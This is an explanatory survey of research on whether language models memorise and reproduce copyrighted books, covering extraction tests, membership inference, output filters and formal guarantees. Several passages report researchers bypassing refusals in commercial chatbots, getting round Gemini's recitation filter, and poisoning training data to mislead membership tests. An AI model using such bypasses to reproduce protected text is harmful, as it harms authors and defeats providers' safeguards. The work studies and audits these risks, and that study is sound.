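In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages met the threshold for extraction from the larger model, Llama 2 70B, only when near-verbatim copies were counted. For 1,289 of them, the probability of the exact text was zero, yet in one such case the near-verbatim copies had a total probability of 0.86. The probability can be zero because the settings limit the model to its 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can never output the exact passage if one token of the printed text falls outside those 40. The differences are often trivial, such as a space after a dash.

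Published memorisation rates can therefore be much too low. For OLMo 2 32B, the standard test extracted 0.61% of passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data. Counting every passage whose exact text had a probability of at least 0.1% raised the figure to 1.42%, and including near-verbatim copies raised it to 2.57%. The rates stayed close to zero on articles written after the model's training.

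### Two hundred books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta, the maker of the Llama models.

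They ran the 50-token test through each book, starting a new passage every ten characters. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable suffix. For their main results, they counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. When the researchers counted only suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time, coverage of *Harry Potter* was still 43%. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, was under 0.4% even when they counted every suffix that the model would produce at least 1% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B and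 Pythia 12B were both trained on *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, but Pythia 12B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was only 0.4% at the same 1% threshold.

An average over a whole collection hides how much of any one work a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. A defendant could quote that figure as proof that memorisation is rare, but it doesn't help Orwell's publisher, who needs a test of *1984*.

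Coverage also depends on how much text the tester supplies. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. High coverage does not mean that a user could obtain the book, because the test keeps feeding the model the real text. In a separate experiment on obtaining *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words, and a short program supplied a chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

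### Four commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their makers train them to refuse such requests and may filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked for the rest. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking the model to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book.

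These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Did researchers have to bypass a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
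| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. Most runs on other books recovered at most 10% of the text, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. The main exception was Claude, from which they recovered more than 94% of *1984* and of two books whose copyright had expired. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, since the 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words.

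The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted from the opening of each later chapter and retried after refusals. The 4% therefore partly measures how firmly the model refused.

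The results also don't carry over to later models, which may have memorised more or less. Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app by the end of November 2025. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) includes a small check on two newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol. The researchers had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones, then looked for runs of eight and 13 words that also appeared in the body of the original. They excluded any run that was in the abstract and used a different paper to estimate how much overlap to expect by chance. The older GPT-4o had a slightly higher overlap, which they think came from near-copies of the abstract. This tests whether models recite text unprompted while doing another task, so a model could pass and still reproduce a whole novel when somebody tries to extract one.

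### Ruling out other explanations

Extracting a passage is convincing evidence of memorisation only if the model could not have produced it some other way. The best check is to run the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen, such as articles or books published after its training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 32B in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles.

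With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but also about 1.84% of the later passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be explained by predictable text. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

The same comparison can give a p-value for one passage. This is the chance that text the model never saw would score as well:

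p = (1 + number of control passages that score at least as high) / (number of control passages + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. With 999 controls, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1%. The calculation applies to one passage at a time. Someone who tests 10,000 passages and flags every one with a p-value of 0.1% or less should expect about ten false positives even if the model has memorised nothing.

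Good controls are hard to find for a famous author, because they should resemble the work in every way except that they were not in the training data. For four books, the researchers used a later book by the same author. A new book can also quote older works that were in the training data. The control for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely been trained on, so the researchers had to remove such passages first.

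They then counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of anything left in the control book. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the threshold was about 10^−21, and a passage with that probability would take almost seven times the age of the universe to extract at a thousand attempts a second. The model would probably reproduce only 12.3% of the book exactly within 100,000 attempts. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only the 68.5% may badly overestimate how much a user could extract. That figure also rests on a single control book, and another might have given a higher threshold. However, raising the threshold 100,000-fold still left 55.6% of the book counted as memorised, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

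Passages that exist in many places need a different check. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) lists software licences, publishers' front matter, standard code and Bible passages among the longest matches from several open models. A model may have memorised such text, but it could have learned it from any of thousands of copies. In the 2025 book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which its developers had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages they extracted from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

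A tester should therefore search for other copies of every matched passage and exclude any passage that is widely available. Reproducing chardet's licence notice, for example, would not show that a model had trained on chardet. Reproducing a long stretch of chardet's code would be much better evidence, unless that code came from Mozilla's older detector.

The prompt can also reveal the answer. A chatbot will repeat almost any sentence on request, and some published research has subtler versions of this problem. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that, after further training, models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. It counts matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table", and the prompts contain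 detailed summaries of the passages being tested. A model could produce a short match from the names and events in a summary.

Cooper also points out that the study never ran its measure on books published after the models' training, so nobody knows what score an unseen book would get. In 24 of the study's 243 results, the measure counted 20–51% of a book as memorised, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper doesn't dispute the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words. The criticism is persuasive, but Cooper is not a neutral party, having worked on competing measures and on all four extraction studies by "Cooper" or "Ahmed" above. Cooper wrote the critique after people preparing copyright lawsuits asked about citing the 85–90% figure.

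### What a test can settle

A long match that passes these checks shows that the passage was in the training data and that the model has stored it in some form. It does not show that the developer trained on the whole book or on a particular edition. The stored passage can matter in itself, since a German court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorised text inside a model can be an infringing copy.

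Showing that a model has memorised a work does not settle where a disputed passage came from. Suppose a columnist's article contains two paragraphs from a novel, and an editor extracts the same paragraphs from the columnist's chatbot. The chatbot could have supplied them without the columnist knowing their source, but the columnist could also have pasted them in from the novel, so the editor still needs the session log. Accidental copying is plausible if the chatbot produces the paragraphs in response to an ordinary request, but much less so if the editor needed thousands of attempts.

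A failed extraction is far less informative than a successful one. The model may not have been trained on the work, or may have been trained on it without memorising it. It may also have memorised text that this particular prompt doesn't elicit, or that a refusal or filter blocks. Ahmed and colleagues failed to extract *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. They also failed to extract *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that had circulated in Books3 for years. The two results looked the same, although only *The Duchess War* could have been in the training data.

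A developer can't rule out that a work is in a model just because nobody has extracted it. Membership tests can sometimes find traces of a work that the model can't reproduce, but these tests also make errors.

### Filters that check a model's output

Providers can also check a model's output for copied text before the user sees it. A filter stores an index of protected or public texts, usually as fingerprints of short runs of tokens, and checks each run in the output against it. If the filter finds a long enough match, the service can block the answer, generate another or show the source. GitHub, for example, lets Copilot users either block suggestions that match public code or see links to the matching code and its licence. The links restore the missing attribution, though a match doesn't prove that the model learned the code from that project.

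In early runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ahmed and colleagues sometimes received an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation about the recitation of copyrighted material. They found a way round this filter, so it reduced the risk of copying without removing it. A filter also leaves the model unchanged, so the memorised text is still there if someone obtains the weights or the provider switches the filter off.

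A filter that triggers on short matches blocks common phrases, while one that requires long matches misses copies with small differences. If the filter requires 50 identical tokens in a row, a memorised chapter can pass with one stray dash in every 40 tokens. Ignoring punctuation, spacing and spelling variants would catch many such copies. Licences and famous quotations need an exception, because they are among the texts that models repeat most and people often have good reason to want them. Blocking every copy of a licence notice, for example, would remove information about where code came from.

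Matching filters cannot detect paraphrases. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote its own version of the opening, with the book's characters and many of its events. None of this text counted as extraction, and a matching filter would have let all of it through. A copyright owner might still object, but detecting such text requires comparing meaning and structure, as editors do with rewritten articles.

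The filter's log may be more useful than the filter itself to someone tracing an output. A log entry that records a match, its source and the time is good evidence that the text was in the output before anyone edited it. The absence of an entry means little unless the provider can show that the filter was on and its index contained the work.

### Mathematical guarantees against copying

In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed near access-freeness, a standard for building models that would make copying provably rare. It compares the real model with a "safe" one trained without the work. For any prompt, the real model may be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe one to output something substantially similar to the work. If k is 10, the limit is 1,024 times, so if the safe model's chance is one in a trillion, the real model's is at most about one in a billion, which is still negligible.

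*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet this standard, near access-freeness, and still copy. The limit applies to one prompt at a time, so small leaks can add up over many prompts. Cohen describes a model that answers each numbered question by tossing a coin weighted slightly towards the corresponding bit of the training data. Every toss is nearly fair, so the model meets the standard, but a user who asks each question often enough can reconstruct all the training data. In another example, the main method for building near access-free models can produce one that recites a work when the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas. Nobody would build these models in practice, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful, but the examples show that it doesn't guarantee that a model won't copy.

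Cohen's alternative borrows the idea of a clean room. It compares the real model with a "clean" model, trained on the same data without the protected work or anything derived from it. A user is "blameless" if they would almost never produce something similar to the work with the clean model. Cohen's alternative guarantees that blameless users will rarely copy the work with the real model either. Unlike programmers in a software clean room, these users may know the original well, as long as they wouldn't copy it. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, because the clean model would repeat it too.

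Cohen proves that this guarantee holds under two conditions on the training. The first is differential privacy, which usually means adding random noise during training to limit the influence of any single item. Removing one item may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount δ. The second is a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any given protected work. The probability that a blameless user copies is then at most:

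(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Here N is the number of protected works that the data draws on, and β is the user's chance of copying with the clean model. Cohen's very rough value for β is 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. With N = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10^−9, the first term is about 2 × 10^−11 and the second is 10^−5. The guarantee is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from δ. An auditor should therefore ask for both ε and δ, although providers are more likely to advertise ε.

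Cohen considers both conditions infeasible for the initial training of a large model. Differential privacy requires more data for the same performance, and making a dataset golden is much harder than removing duplicates. Someone would have to find every quotation, parody and adaptation of every protected work and decide which count as derived from it. Cohen is more hopeful about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, perhaps one with tens of thousands of items. But protecting the fine-tuning data would do nothing about a novel the model had already memorised.

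Blamelessness is harder still, because nobody can check it, including the user. Cohen believes careful people can avoid copying works they know, but admits to having no good argument for this. The theory does suggest a simpler rule for who is liable when copying happens: the provider is, if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for each side could settle that by examining the data.

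## Testing whether a work was in the training data

When extraction fails, a tester can use membership inference to look for weaker evidence that the model was trained on the work. The tester measures how well the model predicts the text, then asks whether it would have predicted the text less well without training on it. The second step is difficult because the tester rarely has a version of the model trained without the work.

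The method comes from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that classifiers trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services could reveal whether a record was in their training data. One of the datasets used in the study held hospital discharge records, where membership alone is sensitive. Researchers have since proposed using the same tests as evidence in copyright disputes, which need a much lower error rate.

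### Loss

Training changes a model's parameters so that the training texts become more probable. The standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text is its loss:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual token after reading the ones before it. A five-token sentence with the probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.02 has a loss of about 1.09 (using natural logarithms). If training on the sentence raises the last probability to 0.2 and doesn't change the others, the loss falls to 0.63.

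The simplest membership test flags any text whose loss is below a threshold. It requires token probabilities, which most commercial services hide.

Loss depends far more on how predictable a text is than on whether the model was trained on it. A standard licence notice has a low loss in almost any model, while an experimental poem may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. A test with a single threshold will therefore flag many predictable texts that were not in the training data. One correction that needs little computation is to divide the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression, since repetitive text also compresses well.

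### The least likely tokens

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. An unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words, and training on the text should make those words less surprising. The score, called Min-K%, is:

Min-K% = average of log p over the K% of tokens with the lowest p

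Shi and colleagues used K = 20. In the five-token example, the score is then based on one token, and it rises from log 0.02 = −3.91 to log 0.2 = −1.61 after training. A higher score suggests that the work was in the training data. The test requires token probabilities, as the loss test does, but no second model.

To evaluate Min-K%, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles about events. Texts from before 2017 were the members, assumed to be in the training data, and texts from 2023 or later were the non-members. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for plain loss. They then tested GPT-3 on passages from 100 books in Books3, the pirated collection, and reported that Min-K% flagged more than half of the passages in nearly 90% of the books.

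### Comparison with a reference model

A better way to allow for predictable text is to measure it with a second model that never trained on the work:

reference score = loss under the reference model − loss under the suspect model

The score is the reference model's loss on a work minus the suspect model's loss. A licence notice with a loss of 0.3 under both models scores zero. An unusual essay with a loss of 3.2 under the reference model and 3.0 under the suspect model scores 0.2, although it is much harder to predict. The tester needs token probabilities from both models, and the reference model should resemble the suspect model except that it wasn't trained on the work. Otherwise the score also reflects other differences between the models.

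The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, extends this to many reference models. In its full form, the tester trains some of them with the work and some without it, records the loss in each group, and computes:

LiRA score = log [P(observed loss | trained with the work) / P(observed loss | trained without it)]

This is the most direct test, but it requires training dozens or hundreds of models, so an author who wants to check a commercial chatbot can't use it.

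### A test that needs only outputs

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a test for services that return nothing but text. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document, collects several continuations, and compares each one with the real continuation. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the score is:

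coverage = tokens of the real continuation inside a shared run of at least L tokens / all tokens of the real continuation

Suppose the real continuation has 50 tokens and L is 5. If the output shares one run of 8 tokens with it and another of 6, the coverage is 14/50 = 28%. The tester can take the highest coverage among the outputs. More samples tend to improve the test but require more computation.

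On WikiMIA, the coverage test had an AUC of 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier test that also used only outputs. Hallinan and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-4o were more resistant.

This test accepts much shorter matches than extraction does, so names and stock phrases can produce a fair amount of coverage in a text the model never saw. The tester therefore needs unseen documents as controls.

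| Test | Access required | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Token probabilities | Predictable text |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | Texts that differ in subject or date |
| Reference model | Token probabilities from the suspect model and a similar one | Other differences between the models |
| LiRA | Token probabilities, plus the data and computing power to train many models | Related texts in the training data |
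| N-gram coverage | Text outputs only | Common phrases, names and quotations |

### Tests that work without the model

WikiMIA's members are all at least six years older than its non-members, so a test could score well on it by recognising old articles, regardless of what the model was trained on. Statisticians call this kind of difference between groups a distribution shift.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" tests that guess whether a text was in the training data (a "member") from the text alone, without querying a model. One test looks for dates and guesses that an article is a member if it mentions none from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the members in the WikiMIA benchmark, more than the best published membership test. A classifier that counted words identified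 94.7%.

Blind tests beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. These are four of them:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published test | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers from adjacent months | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

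The last row shows how hard the problem is to remove. The members were research papers from February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March, yet the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline. The blind test only slightly outperforms the published test in that row, but the published test has very little success to begin with.

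BookMIA comes from the study of GPT-3 and Books3. Shi and colleagues set their threshold by comparing 50 well-known books that ChatGPT had memorised with 50 books first published in 2023. A test that only detected older or more famous books would also have separated these two groups, and would then have flagged most of Books3. GPT-3 may have trained on those books, but the 90% figure is poor evidence that it did.

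If a method that doesn't use the model beats a membership test, that doesn't prove the test relied on dates. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) came closer to proving this reliance. It compared older Wikipedia text with articles from after 2023, neither of which the Pythia models had been trained on. The membership test Min-K% should have found no difference, but it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7, labelling the older text as training data. When both groups came from the same period and only one had been in the training data, the AUC was close to 0.5.

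Shi and colleagues' own results contain a hint of this. When they ran Min-K% on paraphrased WikiMIA articles, its AUC for Pythia fell only from 0.67 to 0.66. Paraphrasing should weaken a trace of particular wording, but it doesn't change the year of the events an article describes.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports five tests on Pythia models of several sizes. Most results were near chance when the texts in the training data (members) and those outside it (non-members) came from the same sources and period. Large models are usually trained on each text about once, among billions of others, so any one text leaves little trace. Members and non-members also share quotations and stock passages, which makes them harder to tell apart.

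### Why an outsider can't establish the false positive rate

A better benchmark would show how well a test works on that benchmark's model and texts. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wouldn't help an author in a dispute with the maker of a commercial model. To support an accusation, the author has to show that the test would rarely flag the work if the developer hadn't trained on it. That requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had been trained on the same data without the work. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to repeat the training.

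Testers use three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues object to each. The most common is to run the test on newer texts, which the model can't have seen, and count how many the test flags. The newer texts differ from the older work in date and subject, so the count may not apply to it.

Another approach is to use only texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff. This reduces the shift, but it works only for material that appears regularly and changes slowly. The cutoff may also be wrong. A developer with an April cutoff may have last collected a newspaper's site the year before, so the newspaper's March articles would not be members.

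The third is to compare the published work with drafts that its author kept private. Final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, which may make them easier to predict. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without any pages of the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne" because of the reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan fiction about him. The published text would therefore score as more probable than the alternative draft, wrongly suggesting that the model had trained on the book.

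Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that avoid the problem: random sequences the owner planted before publication, watermarked text, and extraction of long passages.

Their argument is convincing against anyone who attaches a precise error rate to a test of a closed model. But an investigator can still treat a high score as a reason to look further, as an editor can with a flag from an AI-text detector. The argument also assumes that outsiders don't know the model's training data and procedure. If the developer publishes them, or has to hand them over, someone could train the missing comparison model.

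### Stronger attacks

The early tests may have given weak results because they were poor tests or because models keep too little trace of a single text. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

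LiRA clearly beat chance, but under normal training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of one training set, 713 were members. Many of its classifications of individual texts could also have changed if the developer had trained on the same data in a different order. The attack worked better when data was repeated. Training a small model twice on half as much data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

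The researchers also tried to extract the texts that LiRA had correctly identified. Even the easiest text would have needed about 230,000 attempts to give a 90% chance of extracting it. A model can therefore hold a statistical trace of a text that it will almost never reproduce.

Membership tests work much better on fine-tuned models, which are often trained on a small dataset several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces a test called EZ-MIA and tries it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. At a 1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of the members, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. The test may help someone who suspects that a company fine-tuned a model on a private archive, but the result can't be carried over to a novel that a large model was trained on only once.

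*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of a single exposure to a document. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and its order. They repeated a late stage of the model's training, covering 50 billion tokens, but inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The documents in each pair were matched by source, length and difficulty. The institute's original model served as the reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents. This is almost exactly the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can't make.

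For documents seen once, the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but the trace is small and varies widely between documents. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reference test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined version that accounted for the noise in each document's score detected 8.8%. Tests without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance, with Min-K% at 0.527.

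Detection rates also varied by the kind of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic reference test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full research papers. It caught about 41% of papers that the model was trained on four times and 79% of those it was trained on eight times, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. A widely copied article is therefore a better candidate for testing than an obscure one.

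Later training didn't remove the trace. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full process that turns OLMo 2 into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained. But the study covers only one small model and one stage of training, and larger models may behave differently.

### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines the evidence from all the texts an owner has to test, usually many pages for an author and many thousands of articles for a newspaper. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the owner supplies published texts that the developer may have used and comparable unpublished texts. The tester splits both sets in half, runs many membership tests on the first halves, and fits a simple statistical model to learn which test scores separate the two sets. The tester then applies that model to the second halves and checks whether the average difference between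 the sets is larger than chance would explain.

Using up to 1,000 passages from each source, the method identified training data from every part of the Pile, a large public dataset, with p-values below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when neither set was in the training data. A threshold of 0.1 is too lenient to support an accusation. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that membership tests work on large models only when the tester pools many documents.

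The gain from pooling follows from ordinary statistics. If d is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level is roughly:

pairs needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

Banaei and colleagues measured d = 0.71, which gives 12.3 pairs, or 13 when rounded up. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when the reference was an earlier published version of OLMo 2.

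Those numbers hold only if the unseen documents are comparable, and adding more data can't correct for a mismatch. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from research papers, and training on it also made unseen papers easier for the model to predict. On average, this side effect was larger than the effect of having trained on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

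The dispute about dataset inference is over where the comparison texts should come from. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a detectable shift even when a single author's blog posts are split at random into those used for training and those held out. It proposes generating the comparison texts with a model and then correcting for the differences between generated and human writing. This removes the need for unpublished drafts, but the result then depends on how well the correction works.

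Other researchers have adapted dataset inference to services that hide probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and measures how much its answers change. The change tends to be larger for material the model has already trained on. The test works only if the provider allows fine-tuning. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents another method that uses only the model's outputs. This method can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

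Pooling evidence across many works can show that a developer used a collection, but many owners want to know whether it used a specific work. A newspaper can find good evidence that a developer used its archive and still not know whether a particular column was included.

### Near copies

News agencies sell the same story to many papers, and websites copy each other's pages. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on a near copy of an article but not the article itself. They found 200 groups of syndicated stories in a news dataset and fine-tuned 128 versions of a Pythia model on different sets of articles.

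LiRA's threshold was set in the usual way, to give a false positive rate of 1% when neither the article nor a near copy was in the training data. When a near copy was present but the article itself was not, LiRA wrongly flagged 99.7% of articles. Articles without near copies had about the expected number of false alarms. Other tests did better but still failed badly. EZ-MIA, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%, wrongly flagged 63%. Removing near duplicates before training didn't solve the problem, because less similar versions remained and still triggered the test.

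A positive result can therefore be good evidence that a model trained on this story in some form, but it doesn't identify whose copy the developer used. If a newspaper prints an agency report with a few changes, and the developer has a licence from the agency, the newspaper's version may test positive even if the developer never accessed the newspaper's site. As in an extraction study, an investigator should search for other versions of the text before running any test.

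Copies that shared the meaning but little of the wording had a much smaller effect, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. Because these tests respond mostly to wording, they are less likely to wrongly implicate a developer whose model was trained on another account of the same events. For the same reason, a developer could weaken the evidence by rewording its training data.

### Paraphrased training data

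Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) measured that weakness in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on texts from five sources, then did the same with two sets of rewritten versions, one changed more heavily than the other. They tested every model with the original wording, since that is what a copyright owner would have.

The source texts did not have WikiMIA's flaw. A word-counting test that never queried the model had an AUC between 0.498 and 0.528, about the same as guessing. The reference test was the strongest of those that did query the model. The table shows its results on Wikipedia for a model fine-tuned with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

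| Training text | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.903 | 16.4% |
| Rewritten | 0.752 | 7.3% |
| Heavily rewritten | 0.572 | 2.0% |

Results for the other four sources followed the same pattern.

The tests still detected some training on the rewritten data, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8, when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. Ertan and colleagues argue that this can't support a verdict, because rewriting shifts the test scores and an auditor can't know where to set the threshold. This is a reasonable objection to using a fixed threshold for single works, but they did not test pooling evidence from a whole collection, or having the owner query the model with paraphrases too.

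They also argue, on thinner evidence, that the models kept the knowledge in the texts. Other language models graded each version's answers, and the average score was 49.5 after training on the originals, 52.8 after the lighter rewrite, 49.1 after the heavier one, and 47.8 with no fine-tuning. Training on the originals raised the score by only 1.7 points, so the grades can't show much about what survived the rewriting.

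### From a detection rate to an accusation

At the same rates, a large share of the flags in a realistic search would be wrong, because most of the works tested would be unused. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 works, of which the developer used 100. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test wrongly flags nine of the 900 unused works. If it detects 16.4% of the used works, it correctly flags about 16, so about 16 of 25 flags are right. If the developer heavily rewrote the data and detection falls to 2%, the test flags two used works and still flags nine unused ones, so more than four in five flags are wrong.

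Rewriting the data doesn't reduce the false alarms, because they come from works the developer didn't use. The auditor sees fewer flags in total, and a larger share of them are wrong.

The calculation also depends on the false positive rate for these works being 1%. If it were 5%, there would be 45 false alarms. And the developer may have used far fewer than one work in ten. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if only 0.2% of the candidates had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flags from their reference test would be wrong at a 1% false positive rate.

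*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LiRA. When the researchers used realistic base rates and models trained to avoid overfitting, the share of correct flags dropped well below earlier, near-perfect figures. They recommend using LiRA to rank items rather than to identify a few as certain members. An auditor with limited access to a developer's records could use such a ranking to decide which works to look for first.

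### Poisoned training data

All these error rates apply only if nobody has tampered with the training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues showed in *What Really is a Member?* (2025) that someone who can add or alter text in a training set can make a membership test give the wrong answer about a chosen work. Much training data comes from public websites, where strangers can post.

The attack can make a test flag a text that the developer never used. In one of the researchers' examples, a developer carefully excludes an author's novels from the training data, but the author plants other text online that makes the test flag them anyway. The author then has apparent grounds for a lawsuit. The attack can also hide a text that the developer did use, and altering a single item was enough to do this. Under the attack, several standard tests performed well below chance.

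Counting close paraphrases as members, which some researchers had suggested to make the tests more reliable, did not prevent this. Mangaokar and colleagues also prove a trade-off between a test's accuracy on clean data and its resistance to tampering, so a more sensitive test isn't automatically safer.

Their experiments cover fine-tuning, where each item has more influence than in a large model's initial training. The attacker in their formal definition sees the training set before changing it, which a stranger posting on a website would not. Nobody has shown that a real copyright claim rested on planted text. An investigator who gets a positive result should still check when related material first appeared online and who posted it, especially if the developer has records showing it excluded the work.

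## Finding the training documents behind an output

Someone who can search a model's training data, such as a developer or a court-appointed expert, can go further than a membership test by looking for the documents that contain the same words as a particular output and those that made the model more likely to produce it. These are often different documents, because an output can state a fact from one document but depend mainly on patterns the model learned from many others.

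### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool for searching the open training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool compares a reply from OLMo 2 32B with the model's full training set of 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

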